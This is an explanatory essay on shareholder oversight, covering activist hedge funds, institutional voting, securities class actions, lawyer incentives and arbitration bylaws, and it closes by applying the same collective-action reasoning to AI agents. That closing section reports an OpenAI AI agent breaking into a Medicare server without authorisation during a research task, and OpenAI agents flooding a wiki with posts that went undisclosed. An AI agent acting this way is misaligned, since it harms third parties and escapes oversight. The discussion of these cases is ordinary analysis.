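| Negotiation | $2.94 million | 3.7% |
| Threat to nominate directors | $4.77 million | 6.0% |
| Contested vote | $10.71 million | 13.4% |

If the price rises by 7 percent, the owners gain $70 million, of which the fund gets $5.6 million. After campaign costs, the fund makes $2.66 million if the managers agree in negotiation and loses $5.11 million if it has to fight to a vote. The other owners gain $64.4 million either way. An individual with $10,000 of stock gains $700 and may never have heard of the campaign.

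Fees explain why a hedge fund manager goes to this trouble and an index fund manager with the same stake does not. Hedge fund managers traditionally take about 20 percent of the profits, plus an annual fee on assets. Their share of the $5.6 million gain would be $1.12 million before costs. An index fund manager who charges 0.05 percent of assets a year would collect an extra $2,800 a year from the same gain.

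Even so, such a fund would have little reason to challenge the chief executive who costs his company $20 million. With an 8 percent stake, it would gain $1.6 million from ending that loss, which is less than the average cost of negotiating. Activists look for changes that would substantially raise the share price, such as a sale or a new strategy.

Activism is also not reliably profitable for the funds. The activists Gantchev studied achieved their stated aims in about 29 percent of campaigns, and their targets beat the market by about 4 percent a year. Gilson and Gordon report that costs cut the funds' returns by two thirds. Burkart and Lee (2019) cite the same research in *Activism and Takeovers* but put costs at a third of the gross return. The most successful quarter of the funds earned most of the profits.

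An activist fund cannot easily get the other owners to share its costs, because institutions that agreed to do so would fall under the rules on group holdings that Black criticised. Its profit therefore has to come from the shares it bought before anyone else knew its plans.

### Activists propose and institutions decide

An activist fund with 8 percent of a company's stock cannot win a vote alone. Gilson and Gordon argue that managers listen because the fund might persuade the institutions that own most of the company. In 2011 institutions held more than 70 percent of the stock of the thousand largest American companies.

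Gilson and Gordon call institutional investors such as mutual funds "rationally reticent", meaning that they will respond to a proposal but seldom make one. Suppose a mutual fund owns 5 percent of a company, and that stake makes up 3 percent of the fund's assets. If the fund runs a campaign that raises the share price by 10 percent, its portfolio gains 0.3 percent before costs, and 95 percent of the benefit goes to other owners, including rival funds. The manager might attract more customers by spending the money on advertising.

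Once an activist has found the problem, written a plan and nominated directors, the institution only has to judge the plan and the nominees. Gilson and Gordon regard this as a sensible division of labour, in which activists specialise in finding problems and framing the choice, while institutions specialise in holding diversified portfolios and deciding between the alternatives put to them. Institutions' votes become more valuable because activists give them something worth voting on.

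Gantchev's data fit this account. An activist's chance of success did not appear to depend on the size of its stake, and targets had more institutional ownership than other companies. Only about 30 percent of the funds that filed a Schedule 13D went on to negotiate. Gilson and Gordon infer that funds sound out the institutions first and drop plans the institutions dislike, although some of the funds that did not negotiate may only have wanted a cheap stock.

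Reticent owners also help activists choose targets. Gantchev and Chotibhak Jotikasthira found that heavy selling by institutions makes a company more likely to become a target, so investors who sell can draw in one who will press for change. Votes on executive pay may also guide activists. Saffari (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, reports that about 12 percent of the companies that lost such a vote in 2025 had drawn an activist so far in 2026, compared with a usual rate of about 5 percent, though weak performance probably causes both the lost votes and the activism.

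### Is it better to campaign or to buy the company?

Burkart and Lee compare the activist with the takeover bidder. Other owners free-ride on a bidder before she improves the company, by refusing to sell for less than the improved value. They free-ride on an activist after she improves it, by sharing a gain that she paid for.

Suppose an investor owns 10 percent of a company whose other shareholders all have small stakes. She can add $100 million to its value at a personal cost of $7 million, or $200 million at a cost of $20 million. She can buy another 40 percent and take control, or keep her 10 percent and win support for her plan by campaigning.

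| | Buys control | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement she chooses | $200 million | $100 million |
| Her cost | $20 million | $7 million |
| Gain to the other owners | $180 million | $90 million |
| Her profit | nothing | $3 million |

If she bought enough shares to own half, she would choose the larger plan, since it would bring her $50 million more for an extra $13 million in costs. The small owners foresee this and won't sell unless the price includes the full $200 million. She therefore gains only on her original 10 percent, and that $20 million just covers her cost. If she campaigns with only her 10 percent, the larger plan would bring her $10 million more for the extra $13 million, so she chooses the smaller one and keeps $3 million. She makes more from the campaign than from buying half the shares, although the campaign creates less value.

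The example assumes that the campaign itself costs nothing. If it cost the $10.71 million of an average contested vote, she would do neither.

Burkart and Lee find that an activist can often do better by pressing the board to sell the whole company. Shareholders cannot hold out against a merger the board has negotiated, and a buyer who ends up with all the shares has a strong incentive to improve the business. If the buyer in this example paid the owners $150 million of the $200 million, the investor would receive $15 million without carrying out either plan. The studies they cite find higher profits in campaigns of this kind than in others. According to The Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism In The Energy Sector* (2026), a record 22 percent of activists' demands in the first nine months of 2026 were for the company to sell itself.

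### How a holder of 0.02 percent beat ExxonMobil

A 2021 vote at ExxonMobil clearly showed that institutional investors decide these contests. Engine No. 1, a new investment firm, ran four candidates for the board, arguing that the company had no credible plan for a world that burns less oil and that its directors had too little experience in the energy business outside Exxon. The firm owned only about 0.02 percent of the shares, worth about $40 million, but shareholders elected three of its candidates to the 12-member board.

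BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held about a fifth of the company, each voted for at least some of Engine No. 1's candidates, and several large public pension funds backed the campaign. None of these investors had nominated anyone, but Engine No. 1 would have had no chance without their support.

Engine No. 1 reportedly spent about $12.5 million on the campaign, so the campaign alone would have had to raise ExxonMobil's share price by roughly 30 percent for the gain on the firm's stake to cover that expense. But the victory made the firm famous, and within weeks it launched an index fund that it promoted by emphasizing how the fund would vote its shares. Gilson and Gordon had noted that intervention sometimes doubles as marketing. Such a reputation is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, but few campaigns attract enough attention to produce it.

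### Do the target companies do better?

Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008), in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, studied American campaigns from 2001 to 2006. Around the announcement of a campaign, the target's shares rose about 7 percent more than market movements would explain, and the gain did not reverse during the following year. The funds succeeded at least partly in two thirds of cases, a higher rate than Gantchev found, probably because this study includes partial successes. Afterwards, the targets paid out more to shareholders, improved their operating performance and replaced their chief executives more often.

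A year may be too short to reveal the harm critics fear. A company can please investors by cutting research, and the damage may appear long after the fund has sold. In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) therefore followed targets for five years. They found no sign that early gains came at the expense of later performance, even after hostile campaigns and campaigns to limit investment. They also found no abnormal losses after the activist sold. OCEG's *Hedge Fund Activism*, a summary of the study, reports that the sample included almost 2,000 interventions and that operating performance relative to peers improved through the fifth year.

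The averages in this research give every target the same weight, so they can overstate how much shareholders gain overall. Suppose one target is worth $20 million and gains 50 percent, while four others are worth $1 billion each and do not move. The average target gains 10 percent, but the owners' combined wealth rises by only a quarter of 1 percent. In *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018) found that the long-term gains came from the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average. The other four fifths showed no significant gain, and neither did the whole sample when larger companies counted for more. They also found no evidence that activists harmed shareholders.

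The weighted result is more relevant to dispersed owners, because most of their money is in large companies. It does not contradict the 7 percent rise at the announcement, which was measured over a few weeks rather than years. But given this result, it is hard to claim that activism has made the typical shareholder noticeably richer.

Researchers also disagree about how many of these companies would have recovered without the activist. Wachtell Lipton's *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value* (2015) cites a study by Martijn Cremers and three colleagues, which concluded that activism is more likely to destroy long-term value than to create it. The law firm has campaigned for restrictions on activists, so its praise for the study is weak evidence, but it is still hard to know how a target would have done without the activist. Studies of targets also leave out companies that improved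 because their managers feared being targeted.

### Who pays for the gain?

A rise in the share price is not always a gain to society, because shareholders can gain at others' expense. If a company borrows heavily to pay its shareholders a dividend, its existing lenders bear more risk for the same interest. April Klein and Emanuel Zur (2011), in *The Impact of Hedge Fund Activism on the Target Firm's Existing Bondholders*, found that targets' bonds lost 3.9 percent around the first Schedule 13D filing and a further 4.5 percent over the rest of the year. In a company with $1 billion of shares and $300 million of bonds, the first loss would be $11.7 million, about a sixth of a $70 million gain to shareholders. If the company had $1 billion of bonds, the loss would be more than half of that gain.

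Workers may lose as well. Using census records of individual plants, Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and Hyunseob Kim found in *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015) that targeted firms became more productive in the three years after a campaign, while employees' hours fell and their wages stagnated. The higher productivity suggests that activists do more than move money from one group to another, but workers received little of the gain.

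Another complaint is that some shareholders sell too soon. Suppose the fund with 8 percent tells several friendly funds what it is about to disclose, and they buy another 10 percent at the old price. Critics call such a group a wolf pack. The shareholders who sold to it miss a 7 percent rise, worth $7 million in total, and the fund now has 18 percent of the votes on its side. If the funds had agreed to act together, the law would have required them to disclose their joint holding at 5 percent, but an unspoken understanding is hard to prove. John Coffee, the critic of easy selling, counts this leak of information among the costs of activism in *The Agency Costs of Activism* (2017).

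But most of the sellers would have sold anyway, and the owners of the other 82 percent benefit if the pack makes the campaign more likely to succeed. The allies also bear some of the risk that a lone activist would carry. Gilson and Gordon opposed a shorter disclosure deadline because early purchases pay for the monitoring. The dispute is therefore about how much sellers should lose so that the remaining owners can have a monitor, and no study described here measures both the sellers' loss and the remaining owners' gain.

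### Settling before anyone votes

Since 2022, the SEC has required contested elections to use universal proxy cards, which list every candidate. Suppose an activist nominates three people for a nine-seat board. Previously, a shareholder voting by proxy generally had to return one side's card and could not freely mix the two slates. Now she can vote for any nine of the twelve candidates, so she might replace only the weakest director with the strongest challenger. Saffari concludes that the card has made it easier to win a single seat but nearly impossible to win a majority of the board at the ballot.

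Activists usually win board seats through settlements before a vote. Diligent (2026), which sells governance data, counted 12 proxy contests at American companies in the first half of 2026, a third fewer than a year earlier. Activists won 84 of their 85 board seats through settlements, or 99 percent, up from 88 percent in the same period of 2025 and 86 percent in 2024. EIN Presswire attributes the preference for settling largely to uncertainty about how votes will turn out, which universal proxy cards and the changes at fund managers and proxy advisers have increased.

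Gilson and Gordon's argument depends on institutional investors making the final decision, which they may not do when a company settles with an activist before a vote. Coffee objects that activists who rarely hold 10 percent are imposing their plans on investors who own far more, and reports that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard have complained of being left out. Gilson and Gordon would answer that managers settle because they expect the institutions to support the activist, so the threat of a vote has the same effect as a vote.

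Settlements reflect how shareholders would vote only if managers lose from a defeat in proportion to what shareholders would gain. Suppose a chief executive thinks he has a one-in-four chance of losing a contest, which would cost him $20 million in future pay. He will accept any settlement that costs him less than $5 million, and adding two new directors may cost him almost nothing. The activist can then win seats even though, by the chief executive's own estimate, shareholders had a three-in-four chance of rejecting its candidates. According to Coffee, the activist sometimes also receives private benefits in the settlement.

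Institutions may also have become less willing to help activists. Mondaq reports that many hesitate to raise contentious matters with companies since SEC staff narrowed the use of the short disclosure form in 2025. They can still vote for an activist's candidates, but an activist who cannot learn their views has less leverage in negotiations.

Whether activism rose or fell in 2026 depends on whose count is used. The table gives counts from Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026), Barclays (2026), Saffari's firm Anteris Advisors and the Conference Board, a business research group, in that order. The Anteris figures run only to June 15, and Lazard's figure for 2025 is calculated from the growth Lazard reports.

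| Campaigns counted | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | about 153 | 184 |
| Worldwide, companies above $500 million | 130 | 136 |
| United States, companies above $250 million | 88 | 104 |
| Russell 3000 companies, including exempt solicitations | 254 | 95 |

An exempt solicitation is a public appeal to other shareholders that does not ask for their proxies, and it costs little more than a letter. The Conference Board's percentages in *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) imply that these appeals fell from about 350 in the first half of 2024 to 58 in 2026, while all other campaigns rose from about 26 to 37. In January 2026, SEC staff said they would object to voluntary notices of such appeals from anyone holding less than $5 million of the company's stock. Funds that can afford a full campaign are as active as before, but small holders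 have largely lost a cheap way to alert other owners.

There are few activists. Barclays counted 99 that launched campaigns worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, and Elliott Investment Management alone launched 16 of the 179 campaigns. Only two of the 36 proxy contests in Marchis-Mouren and Lapore's data took place at S&P 500 companies, where small investors have most of their money.

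## Can a lawyer paid from the recovery stand in for thousands of small claimants?

Activist funds look for changes that will raise a share price, so they have little reason to pursue a manager who lied about last year's sales. American law leaves much of that work to private lawyers. Suppose a company overstates its sales, and its shares trade at $52 instead of $50 until the truth comes out. If 100,000 people each bought 100 shares at the inflated price, each has lost $200, and together they have lost $20 million. None will sue alone, because the case would cost $2 million and recover at most $200.

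A lawyer can sue on behalf of all the holders at once. If he may keep 25 percent of what he recovers, a full recovery earns him $5 million, so spending $2 million of his own money is profitable on average if his chance of winning is above 40 percent. The holders owe him nothing if he loses, and American courts normally make each side pay its own lawyers. The fee gives him a larger fraction F of the group's gain than any single holder has. This makes him a concentrated monitor, a party whose stake, fee or mandate is large enough to make watching the agent worthwhile.

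In a securities class action, everyone who lost money in the same way belongs to the class unless they ask to leave it. Small shareholders who do nothing usually lose their influence, as when they don't vote their shares, but in a class action someone still acts for them.

### Whose claim is it?

Shareholders' lawyers bring two main kinds of suit. In a class action, such as the police pension fund's case over ExxonMobil's voting programme, shareholders sue for their own losses. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf for harm done to it.

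| | Class action | Derivative suit |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The company overstated its sales | The chief executive overpaid his brother for supplies |
| Who receives the money | Members of the class | The company |
| Who pays the lawyer | The class, from the recovery | The company, with the court's approval |
| Main obstacle | Showing that the whole class relied on the false statement | Showing that the board cannot be trusted with the decision to sue |

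An investor who sues for fraud under federal law must have relied on the false statement. Few small investors read company reports, and asking each of 100,000 investors what they had read would make a class action unworkable. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume reliance instead. The price in a well-developed market reflects what companies say publicly, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the statement, even if she has never seen it. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

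The presumption protects uninformed investors, but their lawyers still have to measure how much the lie affected the price. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) reports that on July 20, 2026, a federal appeals court reversed an order that had allowed a class action against Boeing. The plaintiffs had not explained how they would calculate the price inflation on each day. The calculation is easy if the inflation is always $2, but a company that releases several misleading statements over two years may have inflated its price by a different amount each month.

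In a derivative suit the claim belongs to the company, and the board decides whether a company sues. A shareholder must therefore first demand that the board act, or show that a demand would be futile. Delaware courts excuse the demand if at least half of the directors could not judge it impartially, for example because they profited from the deal or depend on someone who did. If the only such directors on a board of nine are the chief executive and two close friends, the shareholder must ask the board first, and a court will usually respect a refusal. She could sue without asking if five of the nine had such ties.

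This rule stops someone with 100 shares from spending the company's money on a lawsuit that other owners do not want, much as the exclusions in Rule 14a-8 limit shareholder proposals. It also usually leaves the chief executive's colleagues to decide whether to sue him.

### Who watches the lawyer?

The lawyer is also an agent, and the 100,000 holders have no more reason to monitor him than they had to monitor the managers. Suppose the company offers $8 million early in the case, when he has spent very little. A trial would cost him $2 million and has an even chance of winning the full $20 million.

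| | Settle for $8 million | Go to trial (average result) |
|---|---|---|
| Class, after the fee | $6 million | $7.5 million |
| Lawyer, after his costs | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $8 million | $8 million |

The lawyer does better with the settlement, even though the class would do better with the trial. He prefers any offer above $2 million to a trial, whereas the class should refuse anything below $10 million, so a company that understands this can settle cheaply.

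With these numbers the settlement only moves $1.5 million from the class to the lawyer. With better evidence, it also reduces the total they share. If the chance of winning is 70 percent, a trial would produce $12 million on average after costs, $4 million more than the settlement, but the lawyer would receive only $1.5 million of it, so he still takes the $8 million offer. He prefers the trial only if his chance of winning is above 80 percent. A judge must approve the settlement, but the lawyer and the defendant both want it, so often nobody argues against it.

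Coffee (1986), in *Understanding the Plaintiff's Attorney*, analysed these suits as a conflict between principals and their agent, and Law & Liberty's *Can the Rule of Law Afford the Private Attorney General?* counts him among the first to do so. He stressed that the method of payment matters. Courts then often paid lawyers for their hours instead of giving them a share of the recovery, so the fee did not depend on what the class received. A company could therefore offer the class very little and agree not to contest a generous bill. In derivative suits, the company can similarly pay the lawyer and promise a new committee or a revised policy, while recovering no money from the managers.

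*The Plaintiffs' Attorney's Role in Class Action and Derivative Litigation* (Macey and Miller 1997, first published in 1991) describes the lawyer as an entrepreneur whose supposed clients have little control over him. It proposes that courts auction some of these claims, with the winning bidder paying the class at once and keeping whatever he later recovers. In the example with a 70 percent chance of winning, bidders could offer up to $12 million, and the winner would go to trial because he would keep the whole gain.

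An auction would remove the conflict, but bidders would have to value the claim before seeing the company's documents, and few law firms could risk $12 million on one case. Some judges later tried a milder version, in which firms bid on the fee they would charge.

### Letting the largest loser lead

Before 1995, judges often gave control of a class action to the first lawyer to file, so firms raced to sue within days or hours of a fall in the share price. To have clients ready, some firms lined up investors who owned a few shares in each of many companies. *The Indictment of the Milberg Weiss Law Firm* (Dorf 2006) describes the charge that the country's leading class action firm had secretly paid such clients part of its fees. A client who owns 100 shares and receives part of the lawyer's fee has the same interests as the lawyer. The firm paid $75 million in 2008 to resolve the case, after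 several of its partners had pleaded guilty.

*Let the Money Do the Monitoring*, a 1995 article by the law professors Elliott Weiss and John Beckerman, showed that a few large institutional claimants had suffered much of the total loss in settled cases, and argued that these institutions should choose and supervise the lawyers. Congress adopted the idea the same year in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Judges must presume that the applicant with the largest financial loss should be the lead plaintiff, who picks the class's lawyer with the court's approval. The act also bars paying a lead plaintiff more than its ordinary share of the recovery and its reasonable expenses.

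According to Choi, Fisch and Pritchard, Congress expected such an institution to bargain down the lawyer's fee and keep him from settling for too little. A large investor can have enough at stake to do this. Suppose a pension fund suffered a tenth of the $20 million loss, and close supervision raises the settlement from $8 million to $12 million. After the fee, the class receives another $3 million, of which the fund gets $300,000, enough to pay for some of its own lawyer's time. A holder who lost $200 would gain $30 from the same supervision.

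The evidence since then is favourable but hard to interpret. *Mapping the American Shareholder Litigation Experience*, a survey of empirical studies, finds that institutional lead plaintiffs are associated with better settlements and lower fees. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026) reports that institutions led or jointly led 61 percent of the fraud cases that settled in the first half of 2026, compared with 51 percent from 2017 to 2025. In its analysis, settlements tend to be larger when an institution leads, after allowing for investors' losses, the company's assets and whether prosecutors have brought charges.

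But a pension fund can choose among the many suits filed each year and will apply to lead those with strong evidence and a defendant who can pay. The analysis cannot fully measure the strength of the evidence, so some of the difference probably comes from the funds' choice of cases. The lower fees may also reflect case size, because lawyers tend to charge a smaller percentage in larger cases.

A lead plaintiff can also have its own interests. Public pension funds lead many of these cases, and elected officials influence some of the funds. Stephen Choi, Drew Johnson-Skinner and Adam Pritchard found that state pension funds generally paid lower fees than individual lead plaintiffs, but that this advantage disappeared once they accounted for law firms' contributions to those officials' campaigns.

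Other institutions leave the class and sue on their own. InvestmentNews' *Plaintiff's lawyers said to lack accountability* reports Coffee's view that they do so because class members cannot control their lawyer. The investors best able to monitor the lawyer choose what Hirschman calls exit, and those who remain have even less reason to watch him.

### Who gets the money, and who pays it?

A class member receives nothing unless she sends in a claim form with her trading records. If all 100,000 holders do so after the $8 million settlement, each gets $60. If only 30,000 do, each can get back the full $200. The company pays the same amount either way, so unclaimed money need not weaken the deterrent.

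James Cox and Randall Thomas found in a 2005 article, *Letting Billions Slip Through Your Fingers*, that fewer than 30 percent of institutional investors with provable losses filed a claim. Their data are old, and specialised firms now file for many institutions, but fund managers still have little incentive to pursue claims. An index fund manager who charges 0.05 percent a year and recovers $50,000 for a fund earns an extra $25 a year in fees.

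Small holders may have good reason not to file a claim. In the first half of 2026, the median fraud settlement was 5.4 percent of Cornerstone's estimate of investors' losses. At that rate, a $200 loss yields $10.80, or about $8 after a 25 percent fee, which is too little to compensate for half an hour spent searching through old brokerage statements. Filing is somewhat more attractive if most other holders don't file.

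A deeper objection is that shareholders are mostly paying themselves. The company or its insurer usually pays the settlement, and the company's owners bear the cost either way. If an investor owns a little of every company through an index fund, her fund buys shares at an inflated price in some frauds and sells them at one in others, so over many frauds her gains and losses roughly cancel out. Lawsuits then move money from her as an owner to her as a class member, and the class's lawyers take a fee. Classes receive $6 million of every $8 million that companies pay, and the companies also pay their own lawyers.

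Coffee made this argument in 2006 and recommended shifting liability towards the executives responsible. It is persuasive on compensation for diversified investors, though someone who put $5,000 into one company at the wrong moment has suffered a loss that other frauds will not offset. It is weaker on deterrence, because a suit can cost an executive his job even if he pays nothing. The survey of empirical studies notes that companies discipline managers responsible for false reports, perhaps partly because of the possibility of private suits. Derivative suits avoid this circularity when the managers pay the company with their own money, but not when the payment comes from insurance the company bought.

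### Filings and settlements in 2026

The table shows Cornerstone's counts for the last three half-years, with dollar amounts in 2026 dollars. The fall in value is the drop in the defendants' total market value when the alleged fraud became public.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class actions filed | 114 | 93 | 121 |
| Fall in value | $414 billion | $299 billion | $529 billion |
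| Class actions settled | 32 | 41 | 39 |
| Total settlements | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.2 billion |

A second consulting firm, NERA, counted 118 federal filings in the first half of 2026. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) uses that count to project about 236 for the year. That projection may be too high, because Cornerstone's count fell from 69 in the first quarter to 52 in the second.

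The median settlement in the first half of 2026 was $20 million, higher than any annual median since 2017. But it was a smaller share of estimated losses than in eight of the previous nine years, since the cases were larger. We can't tell from either figure whether lawyers are settling for too little, because a settlement at 5 percent of estimated losses may mean that the case was weak or that the lawyer wanted to avoid a trial. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that, by NERA's count, dismissals rose from 105 in 2024 to 139 in 2025, so plaintiffs' lawyers lose many cases.

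Securities class actions seldom go to trial. Three reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, making 2026 the first year since 2009 with more than one trial. Jurors found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter, but cleared ExxonMobil in another case and an investment firm and two executives in the third.

Cornerstone counted 15 suits related to artificial intelligence in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. They made up 13 percent of filings, excluding merger cases, but 73 percent of the total fall in share value. Seven concerned the development of AI models or tools, and five concerned data centres. All of them alleged fraud on investors. Cornerstone warns that the fall in value does not measure damages, because the share price may also have dropped for reasons unrelated to the alleged lie.

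These suits represent people who bought shares, but users of AI products have also sued as a group. In November 2026, a federal judge in California refused to separate the AI developer SpaceXAI from a proposed class action in which users accuse the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### Bylaws that rule out the class action

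A company can escape a class action if its bylaws require each investor to take her claim to a private arbitrator alone. For years, companies planning to sell shares to the public feared that the SEC would hold up their registration over such a clause. On September 17, 2025, the agency announced that it would not do so as long as the company disclosed the clause. *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) relies on a 2013 Supreme Court decision that enforced an arbitration agreement even though pursuing the claim alone would cost more than the plaintiff could win. The SEC acknowledged that such clauses could deter or prevent some investors from suing.

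The clause must still be valid under state law. In 2025 Delaware barred companies from denying shareholders access to at least one Delaware court for claims about the company's business, as BCLP's *Divided SEC Clears Way for Mandatory Arbitration Clauses in Company Governance Documents* explains. Many lawyers think this rules out mandatory arbitration of securities claims, but the SEC says only that it may. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that the provision covers only claims that people bring as stockholders. On that reading, it would not cover a fraud claim, because that claim belongs to whoever bought or sold the shares.

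A March 2025 Delaware law also narrowed derivative suits. Most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder are now safe from challenge if either a committee of independent directors or a vote of the other shareholders properly approves them. A buyout of the other shareholders needs both. The law also limits which company records a shareholder may inspect before suing, which makes it harder to gather the evidence needed to sue without first asking the board to act.

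Texas went further that year by letting listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. Even if holders in the $50 billion company could pool their stakes, it would take 150,000 people with $10,000 each to reach 3 percent. To find them, a lawyer would have to do most of the organising that his fee was supposed to make unnecessary.

On December 1, 2025, Zion Oil & Gas adopted the first mandatory arbitration bylaw since the SEC changed its policy on such provisions. Zion's board acted under Texas law without a shareholder vote, according to Goodwin's *Reactions to the SEC's Change in Policy to Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025). The proxy adviser ISS treats these clauses as a possible reason to oppose directors, so the main check on the clauses outside court is director elections, in which most small holders will not vote.

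The most elaborate version is at SpaceX, the rocket company that first sold shares to the public in 2026. The law professor Mohsen Manesh describes its bylaws in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). A holder needs 3 percent of the stock, worth about $37 billion, to bring a derivative suit. All other shareholder claims must start in a Texas state court, and no one may sue as a class. Only federal courts can hear the main kind of fraud claim, so the state court must dismiss it, and the bylaws then send it to arbitration. Claims over false statements in the offering documents stay in state court. The ban on class actions is weaker for those claims because the federal law that protects arbitration agreements does not support it.

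Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect a court challenge and that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The bylaws are meant to limit that number by putting all but the first of any similar claims on hold. The first result does not bind the other claimants, so SpaceX also gives up the chance to end every claim with a single settlement.

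The change removes most of the lawyer's reason to help the holder who lost $200. He would earn $50 from her case, so he would need 40,000 such clients to recover the $2 million he must spend, and he would have to sign up each of them. A fund that lost $20 million could still pay for its own arbitration.

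## Do the users and citizens affected by AI agents have the same reason to leave oversight to others?

A lawyer can represent 100,000 shareholders because the law gives each of them a claim that he can pool with the others. People affected by AI agents often have no such claim. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little human involvement, such as searching websites for figures or booking a flight. Some people direct an AI agent themselves, others use a product that millions of people share, and others never chose to deal with AI at all.

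In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got into non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The people insured by Medicare had not hired OpenAI and could not dismiss it.

### Where does the apathy argument hold?

The argument applies only when there are many principals, each has a small stake, they all share the benefit of monitoring, and the burden of monitoring is greater than what any one of them would gain. The table applies these conditions to three positions.

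| Condition | Person checking her own AI agent | User of a shared AI product | Citizen who is not a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people share the gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each has a small stake | Depends on the task | Usually | Not always |
| Checking costs more than one person gains | For small tasks | Yes | Yes, and it may be impossible |
| She can leave | Yes | Yes, if a rival is better | No |

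Suppose a woman's AI agent orders her groceries and makes a $40 mistake once in a hundred orders. Reading an order takes a minute, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour, and saves her 40 cents on average, so she stops reading them. If the agent books flights and makes a $400 mistake equally often, reading each booking saves her $4 on average, so she keeps doing it. In both cases she bears all the losses herself, so nobody is free-riding. This reasoning fails when the mistakes hurt someone else. In June, an AI agent that OpenAI was running for its own purposes entered a server belonging to the Australian government.

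Users of one AI developer are much closer to small shareholders. Suppose 100 million subscribers would each pay $10 a year to stop the developer from using their conversations in a certain way, and a $5 million campaign would stop it. Success would be worth $1 billion a year to them together, but a subscriber who paid for the campaign would get only $10 a year of that benefit. Leaving does protect a subscriber better than it protects a shareholder, who usually sells after the price has fallen. The subscriber avoids the harm from the day she cancels, and if she pays $20 a month, the developer loses $240 a year. But her leaving doesn't protect other users, and the developer loses no subscription revenue when a user of the free version leaves.

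Citizens who are not customers of an AI developer have no contract with it to end. Strictly speaking, they are not its principals, because it does not act for them. Their agent is the government, which they have to monitor through elections that decide many other questions at once.

The stakes for users and citizens are sometimes large. Suppose a safety rule would spare each of 340 million Americans a one-in-10,000 chance of death. If we value a life at $10 million, the rule is worth $1,000 to each of them. If one woman's letter to her senator raises the rule's chance of passing by one in ten million, the letter is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. She has little reason to write, despite her large stake, because her letter is so unlikely to change the outcome.

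The result changes if she cares even slightly about other people. The same letter is worth $34,000 to all Americans combined, so if she values a dollar of harm to others at one cent, as in the river example, writing it is worth $340 to her. Both probabilities are guesses, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary gains nothing by writing. But whether people are selfish matters far more to this argument when a harm threatens everyone than when a chief executive misuses an aircraft.

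### Who knew about the Medicare intrusion, and when?

On November 23, 2026, at a senator's request, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The table follows the account in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, with dates in Australian time. Other reports date the intrusion to June 18, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

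| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The AI agent opens non-public files | Apparently nobody |
| By August 12 | OpenAI reviews records of past training and test runs | OpenAI's security team |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | Nobody in government |
| September 11 | Staff check the inbox | Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
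| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| September 17 | Services Australia gives a briefing | The responsible minister's advisers |
| September 19 | The minister's office passes on the news | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces the breach | The public |

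OpenAI had asked the AI agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI knew about the hacks for at least 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the company hadn't contacted ministers because staff saw a technical matter and looked for "the technical counterparties".

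For 97 days the public had nothing to read about the breach, so apathy doesn't explain why people heard nothing about it. An owner of 100 shares who suspects the chief executive can at least start with the published accounts. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI is now spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of its own records for similar incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

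Once the news was public, citizens had the usual reason to leave oversight to others. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Even if the response had cost A$27 million, that would be about A$1 per resident. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If so, even the agency that ran the server had not filed a report.

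Another case came to light only because outsiders investigated. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. After researchers reconstructed the deleted pages and published a report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Few people had a reason to complain because the site was almost unused.

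### What do shareholders have that users and citizens lack?

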